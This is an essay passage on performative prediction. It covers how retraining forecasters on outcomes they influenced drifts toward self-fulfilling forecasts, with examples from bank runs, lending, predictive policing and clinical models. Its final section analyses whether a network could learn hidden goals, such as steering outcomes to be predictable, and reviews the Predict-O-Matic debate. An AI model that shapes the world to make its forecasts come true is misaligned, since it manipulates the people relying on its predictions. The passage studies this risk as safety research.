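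Miller and colleagues construct a case that meets every condition for convergence, yet retraining converges to the model with the highest loss after deployment. With convenient values put into their general formula, the model has one parameter θ, deploying it makes every data point z equal 0.7θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.7, so retraining converges to θ = 0. But the loss after deployment is −0.2θ², which is highest at 0. If θ may range from −10 to 10 and starts at 10, it starts with the lowest possible loss, −20. The next two refits take θ to 7 and 4.9, and the loss after deployment rises to −9.8 and −4.8 on its way to 0. Each refit lowers the loss on the data the developers already have, but deploying the new model changes the data and raises the loss by more than the refit lowered it. Widening the range of θ can make the gap between the lowest possible loss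 and the loss at θ = 0 arbitrarily large.

With half the squared error on a yes-or-no event, the damage is limited because a self-consistent forecast never has an expected loss above 0.125. Retraining can still raise the loss, though. Suppose the event's probability is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p when the forecast is p. A forecast of 0.1 is then 16 percentage points too low and has an expected loss of 0.109. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.5, which is accurate but less informative because the event is now a coin toss, and the expected loss rises to 0.125.

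Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a forecaster only where exactly one forecast is self-consistent and that forecast is desirable. Anyone applying this rule needs to know a good deal about f before publishing anything. A newspaper that had only ever printed forecasts near 0.9 could not learn from the outcomes that 0.1 would have been accurate too.

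## Which self-confirming forecast is reached when nothing ranks them?

The average supervised update does not favour any stable forecast over another, so if training followed that average in small steps, the starting forecast would determine which one it reached. But developers train on individual outcomes, and a streak of unusual ones can push the forecast past an unstable point, into the range that leads to a different stable forecast. Mathematicians have studied similar processes, modelled as draws from an urn, since the 1920s, and many of their theorems apply to retraining almost unchanged. The calculations below without a named source are original applications of standard probability theory, and no referee has checked them.

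### When every forecast comes true

Consider again the fully suggestible public, for which f(p) = p and every forecast is self-consistent. With a learning rate of r, an outcome y changes the forecast from p to

p + r(y − p).

Because y averages p, the forecast's average change is zero whatever its current value, but single updates still move it. At r = 0.1, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.55 or 0.45. The event's probability changes by the same amount, and neither tends to return to 0.5.

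These movements gradually push the forecast towards certainty. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. One update spreads the forecast out with variance r²p(1 − p) and leaves its average unchanged, so the expected value of p(1 − p) must fall by exactly that amount:

E[p(1 − p) after the update] = (1 − r²) × p(1 − p) before it.

At r = 0.1, this quantity shrinks by 1% per update and halves in about 69 updates. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 has less than a 3% chance of still being between 1% and 99% after 690 updates. In the long run the forecast tends to 0 or 1, and because its average never changes, the probability that it tends to 1 equals its starting value. If depositors were this suggestible, a newspaper that began at 0.3 would, in 30% of possible histories, end up reporting that a bank run was almost certain, and the run would happen.

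No update rewarded the forecaster for this. Every forecast was accurate from the start, so there was nothing to learn. But the expected loss, p(1 − p)/2, also halves every 69 updates, so a chart of the loss would look as if the forecaster was steadily learning.

Once a forecast is near 0, it may never rise again. Each month without a run multiplies the forecast by 0.9, which reduces the chance of a run next month by the same factor. Starting from 0.05, that chance shrinks fast enough that there is about a 60% probability that no run ever happens again.

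### Fitting the whole archive

The drift to certainty depends on the step size staying constant. If the developers instead refit the forecaster to every outcome recorded so far, the single forecast that minimizes squared error is the share of past months in which the event happened. Each new outcome then moves the forecast less than the one before, with a step size that falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of outcomes.

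With f(p) = p, this is Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls represents the forecast. As Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, this share always converges to a random limit, which from this start is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The expected value of p(1 − p) falls only from 1/4 to 1/6. A larger starting archive keeps the forecast closer to where it began. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of about 0.11.

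Pemantle also gives a criterion for intermediate cases, using a version of the urn in which the number of balls added may change over time. The share is certain to end at 0 or 1 if and only if the squares of the step sizes add up to infinity. Their sum is finite for steps of 1/t, but infinite for constant steps and for steps that shrink as 1/√t, so lowering the learning rate over time prevents the drift only if the rate falls fast enough.

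The outcomes from Pólya's urn have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias is chosen at random beforehand and never changed. An auditor therefore couldn't determine from any statistical test on the outcomes and forecasts whether a forecaster slowly created a 70% risk of a run or slowly discovered it.

Most audiences are less suggestible. In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (1980), Hill, Lane and Sudderth let the chance of adding a red ball be any continuous function f of the current share of red balls. This covers a forecaster fitted to its whole archive, with any continuous reaction function. They prove that the share always converges to a self-consistent value. If f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of converging to each self-consistent value where the slope of f is below 1, and no chance of converging to one where the slope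 is above 1. For the bank, this rules out 0.6 and leaves both 0.1 and 0.9 possible, whatever the first forecast was.

Early outcomes have the most influence on which forecast is reached. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, describe early random fluctuations as selecting among the stable outcomes, with applications to chemical reactions, the location of industry and competing technologies. In the bank example, the influence of chance declines sharply as the archive grows. With one run and one quiet month in the archive, the forecast is 0.5, and one more run raises it to 0.67, past the dividing point at 0.6. With 100 of each, the forecast is again 0.5, but it would take more than 50 consecutive runs to raise it past 0.6. Under a constant learning rate of 0.1, by contrast, three consecutive runs raise a forecast from 0.5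 past 0.6, in the hundredth year as in the first.

In Brian Arthur's economic version of this theory, which Pemantle reviews, buyers favour products that already have a large market share, so an inferior technology can take the whole market. Retraining on a forecaster's archive likewise doesn't favour a self-confirming forecast that keeps a bank healthy over one that ruins it.

*Nonlinear Adaptive Processes of Growth with General Increments* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1988) extends the results. One theorem covers a reaction function that equals the forecast over a whole range, say from 0.4 to 0.6, and lies strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere. The forecast then has a positive probability of ending up in that range, but no average pull determines where in the range it ends up. The results for isolated stable values also hold when the reaction function changes over time, provided that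 it settles down, so a gradual change in how far readers trust a newspaper would not by itself overturn the conclusion.

### Certainty can hold a forecast that should escape

Hill and colleagues need f to stay strictly between 0 and 1 because a forecast of 0 or 1 that comes true produces no surprises. Suppose that f(p) = 1.1p for small forecasts. The slope is above 1, so 0 is unstable by the slope test, and at r = 0.1 the average forecast grows by 1% with every update. But starting from a forecast of 0.05, the event has about a 57% chance of never happening again, in which case the forecast falls by a tenth with every update and tends to 0. The average grows only because a minority of histories rise a long way.

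Pemantle reports a similar result by Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès about an investor with two investments. Each day the investor checks one of them, chosen with probability equal to its share of the portfolio. If it has done well, the investor moves a fraction of the other holding into it. On average this favours the better investment, but if that investment's share becomes very small, the investor almost never checks it. If the fraction moved shrinks too slowly over time, there is a positive probability that the whole portfolio ends up in the worse investment.

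### Forecasts stored as log-odds

So far, training has adjusted the forecast directly. Neural networks usually produce a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and then convert it into a probability. With the logarithmic loss, an outcome y moves the logit by the learning rate times (y − p). At a learning rate of 0.4, an update at a forecast of 0.5 is about as large as before.

The updates are much smaller when the forecast is near 0 or 1. After a month without a run, a forecast of 0.01 falls only to 0.00996, whereas the earlier rule would lower it to 0.009. After k months without a run, it is roughly 1/(100 + 0.4k). If f(p) = p, these forecasts are also the chances of a run, and they shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so a run is bound to happen eventually. The forecast therefore never settles at 0, or at 1 by the same argument.

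The forecast should still spend a growing share of its time near 0% or 100%, because it moves more slowly the closer it is to certainty. If we approximate the updates by a continuous random motion, the time the forecast spends around a given logit is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It therefore spends about 25 times as long around 1% as around 50%, and about 250 times as long around 0.1%. Since the logit has no upper or lower limit, the share of time spent in any middle range eventually shrinks towards zero.

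The choice of parameter also affects which forecast is reached, and therefore how often banks fail, though few developers would think of it that way. Starting from 0.3, a forecaster that adjusts the probability directly has about a 30% chance of reaching 99% before it reaches 1%. If it adjusts the logit instead, the chance is about 41%, because the logit, rather than the probability, now stays constant on average.

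### Random steps favour predictable outcomes

The fully suggestible public has no stable forecasts between 0 and 1. When there are several, constant steps favour those whose outcomes vary least, even if the average pull treats them alike. The function

f(p) = p − 2(p − 0.05)(p − 0.3)(p − 0.55)

makes this easy to see. Its self-consistent forecasts are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.55, and the middle one is unstable. The average pull is symmetric about 0.3. At 0.4 it raises the forecast exactly as fast as it lowers it at 0.2, and the slope of f is 0.75 at both stable forecasts. The random part of the updates is not symmetric. The variance of the outcome is 0.0475 at 0.05 and 0.2475 at 0.55, so a forecaster at 0.55 receives random shocks more than twice as large while the same average force holds it in place.

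The *diffusion approximation* quantifies this by replacing many small updates with a continuous random motion that has the same average and variance. Pemantle describes an earlier model from psychology in which a person repeatedly guesses whether a lamp will flash, and the probability of each guess shifts by a constant fraction after every trial. Such models don't converge to a single value, and in at least one of them the path approaches a diffusion as the step size shrinks.

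For the forecaster, let v(p) = f(p)(1 − f(p)) be the variance of the outcome after the announcement of p. The average update is r(f(p) − p) and its variance is r²v(p). The standard formula for the long-run distribution of such a motion gives a density proportional to

(1/v(p)) × exp[(2/r) ∫ (f(q) − q)/v(q) dq],

where the integral runs from 0.3 to p. The exponent measures how hard it is to get from p back to 0.3. It adds up the pull along the way, divided by the variance, so the same pull is a larger obstacle where outcomes vary less. The integral comes to about 0.0167 for p = 0.05 and 0.0080 for p = 0.55. The barrier around the predictable forecast is therefore twice as high, and the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height.

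| Learning rate | Average number of updates to get from 0.55 to 0.3 | Average number of updates to get from 0.05 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 9,000 | about 100,000 |
| 0.005 | about 100,000 | several million |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the forecast would spend about nine tenths of its time below 0.3 in the long run. The figures for 0.05 are rougher, because the shocks there are mostly tiny steps down with an occasional larger step up, which a diffusion smooths out. At 0.1, the learning rate in most of the earlier examples, the noise is strong enough that the forecast moves between the two stable values without staying long at either.

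This selection resembles what the influence term would do. The expected loss is 0.024 at 0.05 and 0.124 at 0.55, so counting influence would also rank the lower forecast first. But a forecaster at 0.55 that followed the full gradient in small average steps would move up, because above one half a higher forecast makes this event more predictable. It would stop at about 0.67, where its expected loss is 0.120, and never reach the much lower loss below one half. Noise can take the forecast there because it moves the forecast in both directions until one of the moves lasts.

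However, the loss itself doesn't determine which forecast noise favours. If the pull above 0.3 were about twice as strong, the two barriers would be about equally high and most of the preference for 0.05 would disappear, although 0.05 would still have a far lower loss. Noise doesn't always favour low risks either. In a mirror image of the example, with stable forecasts at 0.45 and 0.95, it would favour 0.95. Krueger and colleagues' worry about learners that make their audience easier to predict therefore applies in a weak form even here, where nothing selects among learners and no update takes a prediction's influence into account.

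### Smaller steps, larger batches and outside data

The drift is slow at small learning rates. When f(p) = p, the expected variance of the outcome takes about 69 updates to halve at r = 0.1, but about 6,900 at r = 0.01. In the example with two stable forecasts, halving the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005 makes the average wait at 0.55 about ten times longer. It also strengthens the eventual preference for 0.05, because the barriers and the difference between them grow in proportion. A small learning rate therefore protects a forecaster from this bias over any realistic period, but does not remove it.

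A newspaper that covers one bank and retrains monthly gets 12 outcomes a year, so 9,000 updates would take 750 years, while 69 updates at the higher learning rate would take less than six. A model that used the same parameters for thousands of similar events, and retrained as each one resolved, could reach 9,000 updates much sooner. For such a model, r is the fraction of the gap between forecast and outcome that one update closes on the question being forecast, which may differ greatly from the learning rate in the training code.

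Averaging several outcomes before each update has a similar effect. The average of n independent outcomes that follow the same announcement has 1/n the variance of a single outcome, so with f(p) = p and batches of 100, the halving time at r = 0.1 rises from 69 updates to about 6,900. Each of those updates uses 100 outcomes, so the drift per outcome is as slow as it would be with single outcomes and r = 0.001. The outcomes must be independent, as they would be for a hundred banks in separate towns. A hundred depositors at one bank would not qualify, because they all stay or leave together.

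Including outcomes that the forecast could not affect is a more direct remedy, because they pull the forecast toward a fixed value. Suppose f(p) = p in towns where the newspaper appears, and that one training pair in ten comes from a town where nobody sees the forecast and the chance of a run is 0.3. The average outcome in training is then 0.03 + 0.9p, which equals p only at 0.3. The forecast no longer ends at certainty, but the pull from a tenth of the data is weak. At r = 0.1 the forecast's standard deviation around 0.3 is about 0.27, so it still spends long periods near 0. At r = 0.01 the standard deviation is about 0.10, so outside data works best when combined with small steps.

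A forecaster fitted to its whole archive would instead converge very slowly. In Friedman's urn, another variant that Pemantle covers, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 of the first and one of the second, the share of red balls is certain to converge to one half. But halving the remaining distance from one half takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many draws as the urn has already had. Similarly, a trace of outside data would guarantee that the forecaster eventually reaches the right answer, but too slowly to make a visible difference in practice.

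Outside data also work only if the model treats published and unpublished questions alike. A network that could tell them apart might learn the correct 0.3 for unpublished questions while its published forecasts drifted as before.

If the noise is suppressed, the starting point determines which stable forecast is reached, so the choice falls to whoever or whatever set that starting point. Heitzig argues that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one self-consistent answer. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance. The rule gives an interval if the event's probability rises with the forecast, and if announcing a range never produces a probability outside the range that its individual values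 would produce. One end is the event's probability if the oracle gives no answer, and the other is the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from there. If these were 0.4 and 0.1, the founder would hear "between 10% and 40%".

This rule removes both chance and discretion but gives the founder a less precise answer. The outcome still depends on a starting point, which is now the world without a forecast instead of a program's initial settings. Applying the rule also requires knowing how people would react to answers the oracle has never given.

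## What if the forecast also decides which outcomes are recorded?

In the examples so far, every published forecast had a recorded outcome. Suppose instead that the newspaper prints 0.85, the regulator responds by suspending withdrawals for the month, and the developers drop the question because no run was possible. They have no outcome to train on, so the forecast stays at 0.85 even if the right figure was 0.2.

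A forecast can affect the training data by changing what happens or by changing whether the outcome is recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which examines the data behind decision-support algorithms, calls the first *intervention effects* and the second *selective labels*. Even if every recorded outcome is true, selective labels can make the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases the forecaster has to predict.

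The effect on the average update is easy to write down. Let o(p) be the chance that the developers record the outcome after a forecast of p, and suppose that this chance doesn't otherwise depend on the outcome. The average update then follows the slope

o(p) × (p − f(p)).

This is zero when the forecast is accurate, but also when o(p) = 0, however wrong the forecast is.

### A lender that learns only from its own loans

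A lender might forecast each applicant's chance of default and refuse anyone whose forecast is above 0.2. Suppose 15% of a group of similar applicants would default. If the lender's forecast for them is 0.05, it lends to them, sees more defaults than it expected and raises the forecast. If its forecast is 0.3, it refuses them all, though an accurate forecast would have led it to lend, and it never sees the repayments that would have corrected the error.

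Even a lender that starts with the right forecast can stop lending because of a few early defaults. At a learning rate of 0.1, a default by the first borrower raises the forecast from 0.15 to 0.235, which is above the 0.2 cutoff, so lending to the group stops. Three repayments would lower the forecast to about 0.11, low enough that a single default would not push it above the cutoff, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the first three borrowers defaults. Three defaults in a row raise the forecast above 0.2 from any starting point, so at a constant learning rate the lender is certain to stop lending to this group eventually. After that, there are no more updates to correct the forecast.

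Most models use the same parameters for all applicants, so training on other applicants' outcomes still changes the forecast for a refused group, and can make the error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. One tenth of applicants have a feature x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model's forecast of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can't be negative. With this formula, a higher forecast for the small group always means a lower one for the large group.

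If the lender could see everyone's repayments, the best fit would be θ = 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Suppose instead that θ starts slightly above 0 and the lender approves only applicants with a forecast of at least 50%. It then lends only to the small group, all of whom repay, and the next fit raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the model gives the lender's customers a 95% chance of repaying and the other 90% of applicants a 5% chance. Its logarithmic loss is 0.05 on approved applicants but 2.75 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% for everyone.

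Repayment doesn't depend on the forecast in this example, so the whole error comes from selection. The model is unusually rigid. A model that could fit each group separately would have left the refused group's forecast unchanged. But testing either model on approved applicants would not reveal the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair credit models are for applicants as a whole.

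### Patrols and recorded crime

Police records can be selective in the same way. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of incidents already on record there. If the officer finds a crime, that district's record grows by one. Nobody records anything in the other district that day.

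In the model, the officer finds crime at each district's true rate, this rate never changes, and the record contains only a count. These assumptions favor the police, since real records also reflect biases in where and how officers look for crime.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the record behaves like Pólya's urn, so the final division of patrols is random. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime tends to 100% with certainty. Suppose the rates are 10% and 11%. Patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second district 52.4% of the time. But at that division, the second district supplies 54.8% of new incidents, because it has both more crime and more patrols. The next patrols follow the new record, which increases the second district's share further.

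That describes the very long run. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if the two records start equal, the first must grow ten-billion-fold before the second is ten times as large. With rates this close, chance and the initial records would determine how patrols are divided over any realistic period.

The drift is faster if the incident rates differ more and the system discards old incidents. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use that implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Each recorded incident had a 1% chance of being dropped from the record each day. The first district had 56.7% of the incidents and should have received the same share of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged towards sending every patrol there.

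Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first district a long-run share of about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

The proposed correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols visit. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The remaining incidents are proportional to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also tested this correction on PredPol, a commercial prediction program, in simulations that retrained it daily on the previous 180 days. PredPol's predictions varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct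 shares with it, though they were still noisy.

With patrols divided 90 to 10 and equal crime rates, the filter discards 82% of discovered incidents. It also needs some patrols to visit each district, because a district that is never patrolled has no discovered incidents to keep. In the simulations, the officer's destination was random, but Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol's normal use as sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions.

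### When withholding treatment confirms the forecast

Hospitals usually record what happened to each patient, but not what would have happened under a different treatment, so the data can be selective even when every patient's outcome is recorded.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

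An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the model's apparent accuracy. The two groups are the same size, and the hospital treats patients whose forecast is above 0.5.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone received radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Model's forecast of survival | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Survival once the hospital follows the model | 60% | 20% |

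Medical researchers often judge such models by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital has made the worse-off group's prospects even worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens for a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. If the hospital now treats only patients with a high forecast of survival, and treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, the AUC can't fall. Whether patients benefit depends on the earlier policy, because any rise in AUC comes from withdrawing a useful treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, and from introducing one if it used to treat no one. The model's accuracy on the historical data doesn't affect which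 of these happens.

A calibration check would have caught the problem in this example, since the model gives a 40% chance of survival to patients of whom only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if the change in treatment had no effect on outcomes. But they consider a single deployment without retraining. If the hospital retrained the model, the forecast would fall to 20% and the model would be calibrated again. Treatment would remain unavailable, but a calibration check would no longer reveal the harm.

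Under the hospital's rule, 0.2 is also the only self-consistent forecast for these patients. Even the forecast of 0.4, which was right when they received treatment, is below the threshold, so the hospital withholds treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example that includes retraining. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients don't receive it and die, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival. If ECMO improves enough to save some later patients like these, the hospital's records can't show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

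### When successful treatment erases the forecast

Doctors are more likely to treat a patient when the predicted risk is high. Suppose 100 patients have the same test results, and 50 of them would die without treatment. A model predicts a high risk, so doctors treat the patients and save 40 of the 50. The hospital's records show 90 survivors and 10 deaths among patients with those results. Every entry is correct, but a model trained on these records would learn to predict a 10% risk of death from those results.

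Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation of this process that Akhil Vaid and colleagues published in 2023. They used 130,000 critical-care admissions from two health systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, and the simulation altered patients' outcomes to represent doctors acting on the predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results.

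| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then trains a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

*Specificity* is the share of patients without the bad outcome whom the model identifies as low-risk, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The retraining comparison held sensitivity, the share of bad outcomes that the model catches, at 90%. In the kidney-injury scenario, the mortality model had never influenced anyone, but another model's successes had already changed the relationship between patients' symptoms and their deaths.

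These interventions were simulated on real records, so the percentages depend on how the simulation represented doctors and treatments. They don't measure how much deployed models have deteriorated, and many hospitals may not yet retrain often enough to measure that. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use often lack an updating strategy.

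Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why the retrained model misleads its users. The retrained model estimates a patient's risk while doctors are still seeing the old model's forecasts, but the hospital then replaces the old model, so those conditions no longer hold. They imagine a country where risk assessments for influenza lead to widespread vaccination. The next assessment finds little influenza and might suggest that vaccination is unnecessary.

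Retraining can therefore switch a useful treatment off and on. Suppose doctors treat the 100 patients only when the forecast is above 0.3. The first model predicts 0.5, so they treat. The refitted model predicts 0.1, so they stop, 50 patients die, and the next refit returns to 0.5. Liley and colleagues prove that a smoother version of this process can also end up oscillating forever if doctors react strongly enough to the forecast.

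If doctors treated these patients in proportion to their predicted risk, some forecast between 0.1 and 0.5 would be self-consistent. Even if the forecast settled there, it would be a poor guide to treatment, because doctors would need separate forecasts with and without the intervention, as in the Covid example.

No update in these medical examples rewards the forecast for changing anyone's treatment. Retraining entrenches a poor prognosis if doctors respond by withholding treatment, and erases it if they respond by treating the patient successfully.

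### What it costs to repair the data

A lender could approve some applicants at random despite their forecasts. If it approved one in twenty of those it would normally refuse and counted each of them twenty times in training, the training data would represent the whole population on average. In the group with a true default rate of 15%, it would need about 200 loans for the observed rate to be two standard errors below the 20% cut-off. Making 200 loans in a group with a 50% default rate would produce about 100 defaults, though the lender would probably stop early. Counting each case twenty times also makes the updates noisier.

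The medical equivalent is a *hold-out set*, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's forecasts. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from patients treated without it. But if the forecasts help, patients in the hold-out set receive worse care so that later patients can have a better model. A *cluster-randomised trial*, which randomises whole hospitals or teams, would also show whether the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of safety, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

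Randomising public forecasts may be unacceptable. A newspaper that printed a 0.9 probability of a run on a sound bank as an experiment might cause the run. It could withhold some forecasts at random, but this would only show what happens when no forecast is published.

Random forecasts are easier to defend when the stakes are low. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that replaces the model's predictions for some cases with a fixed pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If the predictions affect which cases arrive later, the mix of cases should change with the pattern. In their simulations, influence was easier to detect with longer intervals and harder to detect when more cases went to the real model. The test falsely detected influence in up to 20% of runs. It only detects influence, so developers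 would still have to correct for it.

Keeping better logs is easier. According to ACP Internist, Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions affect clinical decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information. With such a log, developers could identify the patients whose doctors had acted on a warning. But if every patient with the same test results received the same forecast and the same treatment, the log contains no comparable untreated patients. Similarly, a lender can log that it refused an applicant at a forecast of 0.3, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

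This gap also limits statistical corrections. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes *reject inference*, in which lenders estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants from those of approved ones. This works only to the extent that the two groups are alike. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. Reweighting can't help with a type of applicant that the lender never approves, because there are no outcomes to reweight.

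Sometimes the needed variation exists without a deliberate experiment. If loan officers apply different rules, one may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such disagreements to learn about cases that a single decision-maker would have left unrecorded. This gives no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse, and it becomes less useful if all the officers start following the same model.

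Valdrighi and colleagues instead put limits on what the missing outcomes could be. Their method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, uses approved applicants to calculate a range for each refused applicant's chance, and trains the model against an approximately worst case within that range. They tested it in a simulated credit market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. Complete records would have produced a stable model, and their method ended closer to that model than retraining on approved applicants alone did. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the limits made almost no difference.

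The method needs a figure for how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. In the main experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues supplied the correct figure. A real lender with a fixed cut-off couldn't work it out from approved applicants alone. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated it by approving a small number of applicants at random.

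## Can a network come to use its influence although no update rewards it?

Even when the records are complete and correct, the outcomes don't fully determine what a neural network learns. The simplest forecaster in the earlier examples had one adjustable number, which could only go up or down. A network learns a procedure for turning questions into forecasts, and training tests that procedure only on the questions in the data. The procedure may include a model of how people react to forecasts. It may also behave unexpectedly on questions unlike those in the data.

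### Knowing about an effect and choosing a forecast for it

A network might forecast bank runs in many towns, where the chance of a run is 0.28 if nobody publishes a forecast. In half of the towns, a newspaper prints the network's forecast p, which raises the chance to 0.28 + 0.3p. If the network gives every town the same forecast, it settles at about 0.33, which is about 0.05 too low where the newspaper circulates and 0.05 too high elsewhere. If its inputs include where the newspaper circulates, ordinary supervised updates teach it to forecast 0.40 in those towns and 0.28 in the others.

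Readers in some towns may trust the newspaper more than readers in others. If the chance of a run is b + ap, where p is the forecast and a is larger when readers are more trusting, the accurate forecast is b/(1 − a). In a town with b = 0.2 and very trusting readers, with a = 0.5, that is 0.4. To forecast well in a new town, the network has to represent something like a, so in this limited sense training favours a network that models its own effect.

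In a town with the original formula, a network that used its influence to get the best score would print 0.325, but at a learning rate of 0.1 the average update would raise that forecast to about 0.33. Supervised retraining therefore rewards the network for knowing how readers react, but corrects it if it gives up accuracy to exploit the reaction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which defends a design for an AI that only predicts, draws the same distinction. A predictor can accurately forecast the effects of its own outputs without having been optimised for those effects.

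The distinction is less protective when a question has several self-consistent answers. Suppose the network has learned to start from a guess, work out how people would react to it, and revise. In the towns where the newspaper circulates, a first guess of 0.28 becomes 0.364, then 0.389, and approaches 0.40. Every other first guess also leads to 0.40, so training on such questions doesn't determine the first guess. But on the original bank's curve, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.1 and a first guess of 0.7 leads to 0.9.

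A second network might list all the self-consistent forecasts and announce the one with the lowest expected loss. As long as every training question has only one self-consistent forecast, both networks give the same forecasts and receive the same losses, so the outcomes can't distinguish them. On the earlier curve with stable forecasts at 0.05 and 0.55, the second network would announce 0.05, which has a much lower expected loss than 0.55. A third network that always announced the highest self-consistent forecast would have the same training record as the other two.

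Heitzig, who gave the example of the founder and her startup, thinks that rules like these could plausibly give a system hidden goals, such as a preference for making the world more predictable. The argument shows that training permits such a rule, but does not show that training produces one. Revising a guess improves accuracy on ordinary questions, while comparing self-consistent answers does not help when a question has only one, so the revising procedure seems more likely to develop.

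### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about Predict-O-Matic, an imagined machine that predicts anything its owners ask about. In the story, an intern says the machine must somehow choose among self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician answers that its updates only move each output closer to what was observed, which doesn't guarantee that it reaches a self-fulfilling prediction.

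Demski later wrote that he didn't confidently endorse any character's view. In his own posts, he argued that ordinary learning tends to produce *partial agency*, in which a system optimises through some channels and ignores others. For instance, a learner changes its beliefs to fit the world but is not trained to change the world to fit them. Reinforcement learning is different because it keeps track of which outputs led to reward.

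John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not seek self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He called it "dualist" because it would treat itself like any other object in its data. His argument has two main premises:

- *Self-knowledge is not free.* People have brains but must study neuroscience to learn how brains work. A network, likewise, can learn about itself only from data.
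- *The forecast is not an input.* While the network is computing a forecast, that forecast doesn't exist yet, so the network can't check what would follow from it. A stock analyst who fears that a column will move the share price can look for a column that would remain true once published, but this takes an extra step that plain prediction doesn't include.

The premise about inputs is correct for a single forecast, but less follows from it than Maxwell suggests. A network can calculate b/(1 − a) without having its own forecast as an input. It can also learn about its earlier forecasts if the next month's inputs include news coverage of them.

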